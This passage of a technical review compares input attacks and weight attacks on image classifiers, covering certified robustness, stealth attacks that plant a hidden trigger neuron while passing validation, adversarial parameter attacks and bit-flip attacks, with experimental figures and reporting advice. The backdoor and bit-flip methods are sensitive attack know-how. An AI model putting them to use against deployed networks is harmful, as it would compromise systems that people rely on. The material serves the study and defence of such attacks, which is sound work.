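Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee in 2019 that doesn't depend on the inside of the network at all. They replace a classifier $f$ with a smoothed one, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times and returns the label that $f$ gives most often. If the most common label has a probability of at least $p_A$ under the noise, and every other label has at most $p_B$, the smoothed label can't change within an L2 distance of

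$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$, slightly more than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

The guarantee holds because shifting the image by a small $\delta$ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The worst possible classifier would have a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and the formula gives the distance at which that classifier would change its answer.

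The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so $f$ itself may still fail on a tiny change. It also holds only with high confidence, because the probabilities are estimated from a sample. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence is only 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about $3.8\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ raises this limit but makes the noisy images harder to classify.

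Randomized smoothing is poorly suited to L-infinity budgets. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 1.74. With $\sigma=0.5$, the guarantee would cover that change only if the network gave the same label to at least 99.975% of the noisy copies. For a change of 2/255, the length is 0.43 and about 81% would be enough.

### How much verifiers can certify

Melis and colleagues report the highest certified accuracies among recent ReLU networks for the usual L-infinity budgets. They used the field's standard seven-layer convolutional network. The table also includes the adversarially trained teachers.

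| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Melis and colleagues | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
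| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |

The zeros for the teachers mean that the verifier couldn't settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so they aren't evidence that the teachers are weak.

SortNet is an earlier, specialised design in which no output can change by more than the largest change to any input value. An image is therefore safe if the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than twice the budget, and checking this requires no search.

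For the networks trained for certification, only 0.66% of the MNIST digits withstand AutoAttack but are not proved robust. For CIFAR-10, the share is 3.31% at 2/255 and 0.85% at 8/255. AutoAttack therefore misses very few adversarial examples on these networks, which supports its use as a measure of robustness, although networks trained in other ways may be harder to attack.

On MNIST, the certified network is provably more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network. Its true robust accuracy is at least 93.98%, while theirs is at most 89.3%, the accuracy measured under their strongest attack. Attacks alone could not establish this because they give only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

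The gap is much wider on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the best certified accuracy in the table is 34.6 points below the 74.97% that the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues kept under AutoAttack. Most of this gap already separates the transformer from the teacher, a much smaller network that scores only 41.99% under attack. Training the same design for certification lowers accuracy under attack by another 5.3 points and clean accuracy by almost 20 points. A larger network might do better, but verification time can grow exponentially with network size.

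Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has stalled. In tests by Mao and colleagues, a well-tuned version of the 2018 interval method reached a certified accuracy of 35.28%, about half a point below the best ReLU network of 2026. Small differences between methods mean little, because results also vary between training runs. When Melis and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 training with the same hyperparameters for another comparison, certified accuracy at 8/255 fell by 0.24 points to 35.60%. On MNIST, they lead the previous best by 0.03 points, or three test images.

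Published results are probably also a little too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate images, every method gave a worse combination of clean and certified accuracy. Some of the drop may be because they set aside a fifth of the training images for this. The proofs still hold for the images tested, but the percentages are less reliable as estimates for new images.

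### Certificates for changes to weights

The same techniques can bound the effect of changing the weights while the image stays fixed. In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) compute how far all the weights in one layer could move before the network might mislabel a given image. Each weight can change by at most $\varepsilon$, an L-infinity budget. The method is for fully connected ReLU networks, though they say it extends to convolutional ones.

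1. Run the image through the layers before the altered one. Their outputs are known exactly, because neither the image nor the earlier weights change.
2. Bound the input to each neuron in the altered layer. It can move by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute outputs of the layer before.
3. In the later layers, enclose each ReLU between two straight lines and carry the resulting bounds up to the logits.
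4. Check whether the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class.
5. Repeat with different values of $\varepsilon$ to find the largest one that passes.

The result is a safe radius for one image. The true limit may be larger, because the straight lines only approximate the ReLUs.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, give a simpler bound that shows how errors grow. Suppose that the weights in layer $N$ of an $L$-layer network each change by at most $\varepsilon$, with $N<L$. The lead of class $i$ over class $j$ then changes by at most

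$$\varepsilon\;\|z^{N-1}\|_1\;\Big(\prod_{k=N+1}^{L-1} s_k\Big)\;\big\|W^L_i-W^L_j\big\|_1 ,$$

where $z^{N-1}$ is the output of the layer before and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. The number $s_k$ is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron of layer $k$, and $W^L_i$ is the list of last-layer weights for class $i$.

Suppose the outputs of the previous layer add up to 50 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. Each neuron in the altered layer can then change by up to 0.05. If two more layers follow with $s_k=5$, the error can grow to 0.25 and then to 1.25. If the last factor is 4, the lead can change by up to 5. The same $\varepsilon$ in the last layer, with the same total output from the layer before it, would change the lead by at most $2\times0.001\times50=0.1$. The bound multiplies across layers because it assumes that every weight passes the error on in the most harmful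 direction. In real networks many of these errors cancel, so for a deep network the bound can be far too large to be useful.

Changing two layers at once creates another difficulty. If an earlier change moves a neuron's output from $h$ to $h+\eta$, and the attacker also moves the next weight from $w$ to $w+\Delta$, the product becomes

$$(w+\Delta)(h+\eta)=wh+w\eta+h\Delta+\Delta\eta .$$

An input attack produces only the term $w\eta$, because the weights are constants. Because of the last term, the errors from two altered layers don't simply add up. Weng and colleagues handle it with intervals, while Tsai and colleagues add one error term per layer and calculate each from outputs that the earlier changes have already increased.

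Tsai and colleagues also used their bound in training, together with a penalty on large weights. They tested small four-layer fully connected MNIST networks with a version of PGD that changes weights instead of pixels. Under a 200-step attack, the best network was about twice as accurate as an ordinary one, averaged over the attack budgets tested. Training directly against the weight attack was not effective, although training against input attacks is the main defence against them. Since these accuracies were measured under an attack, they don't show how many images the bound could certify.

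A limit on how far each weight can move suits rounding errors much better than bit flips. Weng and colleagues apply their certificates to quantisation, which moves each weight by at most half a step. In the 8-bit layer from the first section, whose largest weight is 0.5, half a step is about 0.002, but flipping a weight's highest bit moves it by 0.504. A certificate for $\varepsilon=0.504$ would have to hold even if the attacker set every weight in the layer to zero, which would make the network give every image the same label. Proofs about bit flips need to limit the number of flips instead, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues' verification method for quantised networks works with flips directly.

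### One theory for both kinds of attack

*On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Higham and Gorban, 2020) analyses adversarial examples and hidden changes to the system in one framework. It describes an image by a list of $n$ *features*, which may be its pixels or the outputs of some layer inside the network, scaled so that every list lies in a ball of radius 1. Both of its theorems use the fact that volume in $n$ dimensions grows with the $n$th power of the radius, so nearly all of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. Reducing a ball's radius by 5% leaves 60% of its volume when $n=10$, but only 0.6% when $n=100$.

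The theorem on adversarial examples makes three assumptions about some class $A$:

- A share $\nu$ of the class lies inside a ball of radius $r$, in a region where the classifier gives the label $A$.
- From every point on the surface of that ball, there is a point with a different label within a distance $\Delta$.
- The class isn't too concentrated. Its density in the ball is nowhere more than $C$ times what it would be if the class were spread evenly over the ball.

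If $P(A)$ is the probability of drawing class $A$, a random image then has an adversarial example within a distance $\varepsilon+\Delta$ with a probability of at least

$$P(A)\,\Big(\nu-C\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\Big)^{n}\Big).$$

The bracketed power is the share of the ball's volume that lies more than $\varepsilon$ below the surface. As $n$ grows, this share shrinks towards zero, so almost every image in the ball is close to a boundary.

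This only works if $C$ stays moderate as $n$ grows, and real images may well break that assumption. Pictures of digits occupy a tiny part of the space of all 784-pixel images. If a class filled only a ball of half the radius, $C$ would be $2^n$, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for $\varepsilon$ up to half of $r$. Vulnerability to small changes also isn't inevitable at this dimension, since on 93.98% of the digits the certified MNIST network has no adversarial example within an L-infinity distance of 0.3, and therefore none within an L2 distance of 0.3. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because $\Delta$ may be large or the class too concentrated.

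### A hidden neuron that stays silent

The second theorem concerns what Tyukin and colleagues call a *stealth attack*. The owner checks the network on a secret set of $M$ validation images. The attacker wants to control the output for one chosen input, the trigger, without changing any result on the validation set. To do this, they add a single neuron. If the trigger has features $t$, the neuron's output for an image with features $\phi$ is

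$$D\,\max\Big(0,\;\kappa\,t\cdot\phi-\kappa\,\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\|t\|_2^2\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. For the trigger itself, $t\cdot\phi$ equals $\|t\|_2^2$, which is above the threshold, and the attacker can choose $D$ and $\kappa$ to make the output as large as they like. For any image with $t\cdot\phi$ below the threshold, the neuron outputs exactly zero.

The attacker doesn't know the validation images, so they choose $t$ at random from the ball. For one validation image, the unlucky choices are those where $t\cdot\phi\ge\gamma\|t\|_2^2$. These form a smaller ball with a radius of at most $1/(2\gamma)$, which takes up at most $(1/(2\gamma))^n$ of the volume. Adding this up over $M$ images gives

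$$\text{probability of success}\;\ge\;1-M\Big(\frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big)^{n}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 validation images, the formula guarantees at least 92% for $n=20$. For $n=10$ it gives no guarantee, because the right-hand side is about −27.

The paper reports no experiments and does not show how the attacker would find an actual image with the features $t$. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) add this step in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*. The attacker picks a random direction in feature space and uses gradients to search for an image whose features come close to it. In the version they tested, the attacker searches for an image near a chosen target picture and measures features relative to that picture's.

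The 2021 theorem requires the attacker to know an upper limit on the number of validation images and a radius $R$ that contains all their features. Let the intended features lie at a distance $\delta R$ from the centre. If the search hits them exactly, the chance of failure is at most

$$M\;\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{2\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma(n/2+1/2)}\;\frac{\big(1-(\gamma\delta)^2\big)^{(n-1)/2}}{\gamma\delta},$$

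where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. As $\gamma\delta$ approaches 1 this goes to zero, even for a small $n$, because the trigger then sits at the very edge of the ball, where no validation image lies on its far side. The theorem assumes that an image with nearly the right features exists for any direction the attacker might draw.

The guarantee depends heavily on how accurate the search is. For 200 features, 2,500 validation images, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=1/3$, the theorem guarantees 95.6% success if the search misses by at most 1% of the intended distance. The guarantee falls to 10.5% if the search may miss by 5%, and at 10% the theorem guarantees nothing. Another theorem guarantees 88.6% success at 10%, but it assumes that the validation images are random draws that spread out over all 200 dimensions.

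### The experiments with one neuron

Tyukin and colleagues tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 87.56% clean accuracy. They added a neuron that takes the network's 128 features as input, and counted an attempt as a success only if the neuron output zero for all 1,000 validation images, which were not used to build the attack. Of 20 attempts, 13 succeeded. With so few attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 41% to 85%.

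The theorem fits this network badly. With $n=128$ and the experiment's settings of $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.5$, the formula would put the chance of failure below 0.01% for a perfect search. But each image had, on average, only about nine nonzero features out of 128. With $n=9$, the formula's upper limit on the chance of failure is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing, though the attack worked more than half the time. ReLU features also can't be negative, so many of the directions the attacker can draw under the theorem don't correspond to any image.

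On MNIST, Tyukin and colleagues gave the attacker's neuron up to 200 features as input and tested it on 2,475 validation digits. They tried both adding the neuron to the network and replacing an existing one with it. Only replacement is strictly a parameter attack, because it overwrites stored numbers without changing the network's design.

| MNIST attack | Added neuron | Replaced neuron |
|---|---|---|
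| Default features, $\delta=1/3$ | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Fewer dimensions, $\delta=1/3$ | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Fewer dimensions, $\delta=2/3$ | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Here the experiments closely match the theory's predictions, even where its assumptions are doubtful. The success rate fell when there were fewer dimensions and rose again when the trigger was moved further out.

Replacement works because trained networks contain neurons they barely use. The attacker picks the neuron with the smallest outgoing weights. In the CIFAR-10 network, 85 of the 128 neurons in the attacked layer could each be removed on its own without changing any validation result. In MNIST networks with 400 neurons in that layer, removing the least-used one changed nothing in over 90% of cases, compared with just over 60% when the layer had 10 neurons.

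Most of the triggers were not adversarial examples for the original network. Before the attack, the MNIST networks gave 14 of 20 trigger images the same labels as the digits they were based on. The CIFAR-10 triggers looked very similar to their target photographs, while the MNIST triggers were noticeably different from their digits.

The attacker needed only a small sample of images to estimate $R$, whereas Zhao and colleagues used up to 1,000 images to preserve accuracy in their fault sneaking attack. Replacing the MNIST neuron means rewriting its 200 incoming weights, its bias and its ten outgoing weights, so the attack suits someone who can edit the model file, such as a member of the development team, better than someone who can only flip a few bits in memory. The guarantee covers only tests on validation images, and a checksum of the stored weights would reveal the change.

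## Comparing the two kinds of attack fairly

The fairest way to compare an input attack with a parameter attack is to run both on the same network. Yu, Wang and Gao (2022) combine the two in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*. Their small changes to the weights make the network much easier to fool with altered images but barely affect its accuracy on unaltered ones, so an owner who checks only that accuracy would notice little.

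The attack only makes sense against a network that is already somewhat robust. An undefended CIFAR-10 network already has close to zero accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so Yu and colleagues attack adversarially trained networks.

### Why such weight changes exist

Their proof starts with one image $x_0$ and a network with a single hidden layer, $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$. The attacker picks a direction $v$ at right angles to the image, so that $v\cdot x_0=0$, with no entry larger than 1. They add $\gamma v$ to the incoming weights of every hidden neuron that favours some wrong class, and subtract it from the others. The network's output for $x_0$ stays exactly the same, because $\gamma\,v\cdot x_0=0$. But if someone changes the image to $x_0+\varepsilon v$, the input of every neuron shifts by at least $\varepsilon\gamma(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values, and every shift helps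 the wrong class. The wrong class is certain to win if the number of hidden neurons is larger than

$$\frac{2A}{c\,\eta\,\min\{\varepsilon\gamma(n-1),\,b\}} .$$

Here $A$ is the largest gap between two outputs near the image, and $c$ is the smallest difference between two classes' weights from the same neuron. At least a fraction $\eta$ of the neurons must have an output above $b$.

For a CIFAR-10 image with $\varepsilon=8/255$, changing each weight by 0.001 shifts each neuron's input by about 0.096. With $A=10$, $c=0.01$, $\eta=0.5$ and $b=0.1$, the theorem then requires about 41,500 neurons. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, many tiny changes add up when they all point the same way, here first over the pixels and then over the neurons.

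A second theorem covers a whole collection of images, at least half of which gain an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$ without any fall in accuracy. It requires directions at right angles to every image. On MNIST, a border pixel that is black in every digit provides such a direction, and a weight attached to that pixel has no effect until someone brightens it. Yu and colleagues say that CIFAR-10 clearly meets the requirement too, but strictly it probably doesn't, because tens of thousands of noisy photographs are likely to span all 3,072 dimensions. Some directions will still come close to meeting it.

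### Adversarial training in reverse

To find the weight changes in practice, Yu and colleagues use 500 images and proceed as follows:

1. Attack the images with PGD, using the current weights.
2. In the first phase, change the weights to raise the loss on the attacked images.
3. In the second phase, change the weights to lower the ratio of the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked images. This restores clean accuracy while keeping robustness low.
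4. After every round, pull back any weight that has moved too far. The limit is a percentage of the weight's original size.

They tested two CIFAR-10 networks and also applied random weight changes to each under the same limits. Each cell below shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

| Limit on each weight | VGG19, random | VGG19, attack | ResNet56, random | ResNet56, attack |
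|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80%, 45% | 80%, 45% | 83.1%, 48.5% | 83%, 49% |
| 2% | 80%, 39% | 78%, 38% | 82.9%, 48.0% | 84%, 39% |
| 6% | 79%, 36% | 76%, 22% | 82.3%, 47.5% | 86%, 14% |
| 10% | 78%, 34% | 77%, 8% | 81.0%, 45.5% | 87%, 1% |

The random control matters much more for the VGG19 than for the ResNet56. At a limit of 2%, random changes to the VGG19's weights reduced its robustness almost as much as the attack did, with a difference of only one point. At 10%, random changes account for 11 of the 37 points lost. Random changes hardly affected the ResNet56, so the attack explains almost the entire drop from 49% to 1%.

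The attack raised the ResNet56's clean accuracy from 83% to 87%. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and the attack seems to have largely undone that training.

In another version, the attacker swaps pairs of weights within a layer, so the layer keeps the same values in different places. Swaps in 30 layers of the ResNet56 lowered robust accuracy to 9%, but they also lowered clean accuracy from 83% to 72%. Yu and colleagues count an attack as failed if the network keeps less than 90% of its original clean accuracy. This network kept only 87%, so the attack failed by that rule, although their table doesn't mark it as a failure.

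Depth made the attack easier. With a limit of 4%, the robust accuracy of a VGG19 with 32 extra layers fell from 44% to 19%, while the original's fell from 45% to 30%. Making the layers 2.5 times as wide made little difference. Yu and colleagues take the depth result as support for a theorem they prove, in which an attacker can lower robustness as far as they like if the network is deep enough. However, they give no random control for the deeper networks, which may simply be more sensitive to any change.

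In the conference version of the paper, Yu, Wang and Gao (2023) extend the existence proof to attacks that limit the number of changed weights. They also report large losses of robustness for networks produced by several robust training methods.

### Changing the image and the weights together

Tsai and colleagues let one attacker change the pixels and the weights at the same time. At each of 100 steps, the attacker moves every pixel by 0.01 and every weight by 0.0005 in the direction that raises the loss, then clips the total changes to keep them within their budgets.

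The two changes reinforce each other. In the bound that Tsai and colleagues prove, an altered layer can multiply an error from the image by as much as

$$\|W\|_\infty+d\,\varepsilon_w ,$$

where $\|W\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute weights entering one neuron, $d$ is the number of inputs to the layer and $\varepsilon_w$ is the limit on each weight. If the largest sum is 5 and the layer has 128 inputs, moving every weight by 0.01 raises the factor from 5 to 6.28. The altered image can then do about a quarter more damage than before.

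The experiments used small MNIST networks with four fully connected layers. The adversarially trained network resisted altered images but was less robust to weight changes than an ordinary network. A network trained to tolerate weight changes was only slightly better than an ordinary one against altered images. Adversarial training combined with a penalty on sensitivity to the weights gave the best result. Averaged over all the budgets, its accuracy was about 24% higher, in relative terms, than that of adversarial training alone.

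Tsai and colleagues used a different training procedure for the adversarially trained networks, and they limited weight changes in absolute terms. If one network ended up with smaller weights, the same limit would allow a relatively larger change to it. Their results are therefore not enough to conclude that adversarial training makes weights fragile.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar result for a different kind of weight change. Storing the weights with fewer bits reduced clean accuracy faster in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. On MNIST the gap widened as precision fell, while on CIFAR-10 all the networks did badly at one or two bits. However, rounding is not an attack, and it changes every weight slightly rather than a few weights by a large amount. Neither experiment involved flipping bits in an adversarially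 trained network, so neither shows whether adversarial training changes the number of flips an attacker needs.

### Attacking the weights during training

Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang proposed *adversarial weight perturbation* in 2020. It adds a small parameter attack to adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\Delta}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta+\Delta),\,y_i\big).$$

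For each batch, the trainer first attacks the images, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on those images. The trainer computes the usual training gradient at the shifted weights, applies it, and then undoes the shift. The network ends up with weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. This method produced the 56.17% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about three points more than TRADES.

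In 2021, Tsai and colleagues argued that adversarial training against weight changes is not meaningful, because attacker and defender both adjust the weights. Adversarial weight perturbation had already produced a gain, which suggests that their claim is too strong, at least when the inner change is small and temporary. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* also reports that training against harmful parameter changes improved both accuracy and resistance to such changes.

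Adversarial weight perturbation is meant to make models robust to altered images, and it changes the weights far less than a bit flip does. A typical setting limits the change in each layer to 0.5% of the L2 norm of the layer's weights. For a layer of 9,216 weights with a typical size of 0.05, that limit is 0.024. If the largest weight in the layer is 0.5, flipping the highest bit of one 8-bit weight changes it by 0.504, which is 21 times the limit.

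A more direct defence against flips is to store less in each weight. *RA-BNN* (Rakin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) built networks that use a single bit for every weight and for most of the values passed between layers. A flip can then only reverse a weight's sign, and no weight can become much larger than the rest. Because such networks lose accuracy, the method widens their layers during training. The table gives the fewest flips, in three runs, that brought a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 to about 10% accuracy.

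| ResNet-20 | Clean accuracy | Flips, any errors | Flips, all images to one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 91.71% | 20 | 6 |
| 4-bit weights | 90.27% | 25 | 4 |
| One-bit, original width | 82.33% | 1,080 | 529 |
| RA-BNN | 90.18% | 2,519 | 226 |

The paper's main result is a 125-fold improvement, from 20 flips to 2,519. But both attacks leave the network at chance accuracy, so an attacker who wants to destroy it would choose the one that needs fewer flips. By that measure, the improvement is 38-fold, from 6 flips to 226. Widening the layers also made that attack easier, since the narrower one-bit network withstood 529 flips.

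RA-BNN is still much harder to destroy with flips than four other defences that the paper lists for the same network, where between 42 and 89 flips were enough. One of the four is a training penalty that removes weights close to zero. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* found that this penalty raised the number of flips needed for every attack tested.

The RA-BNN experiments don't include adversarial examples, so they don't show that RA-BNN resists both attacks. Testing that would take some care, because reducing values to one bit can mask the gradients.

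### Why the headline figures don't compare

A PGD result such as "0.8% accuracy left" isn't directly comparable to a bit-flip result such as "10% accuracy after 10 flips", because PGD computes a new change for each of 10,000 images, while the flips are one change that every image shares. Yu and colleagues tested a shared weight change and, unusually, also computed a separate one for each image. For the separate changes, they used 100 test images that the model still classified correctly after ten steps of PGD. With each weight changed by at most 2%, every image kept its correct label, but all 100 lost their robustness. The shared change under the same limit lowered the VGG19's robust accuracy from 45% to 38%.

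A shared change has the advantage of lasting. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* stresses that altered parameters affect every later use of the model until someone restores them.

Changes to pixels and changes to weights have no common unit of size either. The size of a weight change depends on which bit flips, so a count of flips doesn't measure it. L2 length is also unreliable, because its meaning depends on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, the owner can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing any labels. The same L2 change to the incoming weights then has a tenth of the effect. Pixels have a fixed scale from black to white, and people can judge whether a change to them is visible. People can't judge weight changes by eye, so a limit on the size of those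 changes has to come from the hardware or from the checks that the owner runs.

The final accuracies also mean different things. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label scores 10%, while PGD can reach 0%. Weight changes can in principle push accuracy below 10% too. An attacker who could rewrite the whole last layer could move each class's weights and bias to the next class, making every correct prediction wrong. A network with 92% accuracy would then score at most 8%. A handful of flips can't do this, and an attacker who only wants a useless network has no reason to try.

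Even the same attack on the same design can need different numbers of bit flips. In five trials on an 8-bit ResNet-20, each with a different random batch of images, Rakin and colleagues needed 7, 10, 10, 12 and 17 flips to push accuracy below 11%. Later papers report 20 and 28 flips for this attack on a ResNet-20, though their networks and stopping points differ slightly. A new attack that needs 7 flips would look like a large advance over 28, but it would only match the best of the first five trials.

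### Matching attacks with the same goal

The natural counterpart to bit flips that destroy accuracy is a universal perturbation, because both use a single change that affects every image. The counterpart to a weight change that makes the model mislabel one chosen image is a targeted adversarial example. The table pairs published CIFAR-10 results this way, with a dash for each missing result.

| | Flips that destroy accuracy | Universal perturbation | Weight change for one image | Targeted adversarial example |
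|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Rakin and colleagues, 2019 | Hayes and Danezis | Zhao and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner, L2 |
| Network | 8-bit ResNet-20 | ResNet-101 | Small convolutional | Small convolutional |
| Clean accuracy before | 92.3% | 93.7% | 79.5% | 80% |
| Goal | Any wrong labels | Any wrong labels | Chosen label | Chosen label |
| Access | Read and write weights, 128 images | Read weights, alter every image | Read and write weights, 1,000 images | Read weights, alter one image |
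| Budget or size | 7 to 17 flips | 10/255 per value | Last layer only, size – | Average L2 length 0.33 |
| Images affected | All | All that the attacker alters | One, plus side effects | One |
| Success | At least 88% of correct labels lost | At least 84% of correct labels lost | Nearly every attempt | Every attempt |
| Clean accuracy kept | Under 11% | 93.7% | 78.5% | 80% |
| Random control | Yao and colleagues' ResNet-20: under 1% lost after 100 flips | 8% to 10% of labels changed, other network, 16/255 | – | – |

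The success figures in the first two columns come from the published accuracies. A network that starts at 92.28% accuracy and ends below 11% has lost at least $(92.28-11)/92.28=88\%$ of its correct labels. The same calculation gives 84% for the universal perturbation, which leaves 14.9% accuracy. The two attacks did about equally well, since a four-point gap between different networks is not meaningful. However, the attacker has to add the universal perturbation to every image, while the flips need no further action once made.

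The networks in the last two columns have similar accuracy, and both attacks almost always produced the chosen label. Changing the weights to mislabel one image lowered clean accuracy by a percentage point, or about 100 of the 10,000 test images, while the adversarial example did not lower it at all.

Li and colleagues came closest to a fair test when they compared their one-flip backdoor with a targeted universal perturbation on the same network. The backdoor succeeded more than twice as often, but the two attacks had different budgets, even though they had the same goal. The backdoor attacker also has to alter the weights as well as the images, so the test shows what write access to the weights adds to an input attack, not which attack is stronger.

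Random controls also need to match the attack in the size of their changes. The control in the first column comes from a separate experiment by Yao and colleagues, who flipped bits at random. A random flip in an 8-bit weight moves it by 32 steps on average, whereas flipping the highest bit, which gradient searches tend to select, moves it by 128. Comparing the attack with this control therefore mixes the effect of choosing the right weights with the effect of making larger changes. A stricter control would flip the same number of randomly chosen highest bits in the same layers. The gap between random and chosen flips would probably remain large, because *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* also found random changes far less harmful than those chosen with gradients.

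### Are parameter attacks stronger?

There is a reasonable case that attacks on weights are more dangerous than attacks on inputs. Flipping ten bits out of 2.2 million can ruin a network for every user, and the attacker never has to touch an image. Printing, cameras and cleaning steps can destroy a delicate change to an image, but they don't repair a weight. Khalid and colleagues argue that attackers can rarely manipulate the data that reaches a deployed network. Devices in the field, however, are often within physical reach, and an attacker can disturb them with voltage changes, electromagnetic interference or radiation. Khalid and colleagues also found that placing simple smoothing filters in front of a network made several standard input attacks much less effective. Those attacks weren't designed to get past the filters, though, and attackers who account for such filters usually do better.

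The reply is that parameter attacks assume far more access. Someone with unrestricted write access to a network can make it output anything at all, so it is no surprise that they can do more damage than someone who may change each pixel by 8/255. What matters is what each attacker can do with the same access:

- A user who can only submit images and read the labels can fool an undefended network nearly every time with enough queries. A parameter attacker in that position can do nothing.
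- Someone who can also read the weights needs fewer queries and smaller changes, but still can't alter the weights.
- Someone who can flip bits in memory but has no control over the images can destroy the network's accuracy. An input attacker in that position can do nothing.
- Someone who can do both can plant a backdoor or remove the robustness of an adversarially trained network.

Neither kind of attack is stronger in all four positions. The first position is by far the most common, because every user of a service that accepts images is in it.

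Parameter attacks are also easier to recover from. An owner who notices the damage can reload the weights from a clean copy. Comparing a cryptographic hash of the weights with a trusted record will reveal both accidental and malicious flips, because nobody can feasibly change the weights without changing the hash. An ordinary checksum is less secure, since an attacker may be able to choose flips that leave it unchanged. No comparable remedy is known for adversarial examples. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks fail on about a quarter of test images when perturbations of up to 8/255 are allowed.

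Attacks on weights can fairly be called "stronger" when both attackers can write to memory, or when the comparison is of damage per change. But these experiments don't measure how often an attacker gets that access, so they don't show which kind of attack is more dangerous to deployed networks in general.

### What to report with an adversarial baseline

For attacks on weights, Bai and colleagues report the model's accuracy after the attack, the attack success rate and the number of bit flips. A paper that compares its results with those of adversarial examples needs to report more than these three measures.

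- *The network.* Both attacks should run on the same trained network in the same number format. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* confirmed an earlier finding that quantised networks are easier to fool with altered images than their full-precision originals. The paper should also say whether the network had adversarial training.
- *The goal and the images counted.* These include whether any wrong label will do, how many images the attacker targets, and whether the success rate counts images that the network had already mislabelled.
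- *Access.* What the attacker can read, what they can write, how many images or labels they need, and how many queries they make.
- *The size of the change in its own unit.* For images, this means a norm and a budget. For weights, it means the number of flips, the positions of the bits and the resulting change in each weight.
- *How many images share one change.* If the weight attack aims at the whole test set, the baseline should include a universal perturbation as well as PGD.
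- *Side effects.* Clean accuracy before and after, measured on images that the attacker didn't use.
- *A random control of equal size,* with the same number of changes of the same magnitude in the same layers.
- *The spread over repeated runs,* including runs that failed or reached the limit on flips.
- *The strength of the input attack.* A weak baseline flatters the parameter attack. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, measured a success rate of 77.78% for the Carlini and Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 network that randomly switches off some of its neurons. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the same type of defence to 0% by averaging gradients.
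- *An adaptive test of any defence, for weights as well as images.* In *T-BFA*'s experiments, more than 90% of the flips that sent all images to one label were in the last layer, which suggests protecting that layer. When *T-BFA* ruled out flips there and ran the search again, all three versions of the attack still succeeded, with fewer than 30 additional flips.
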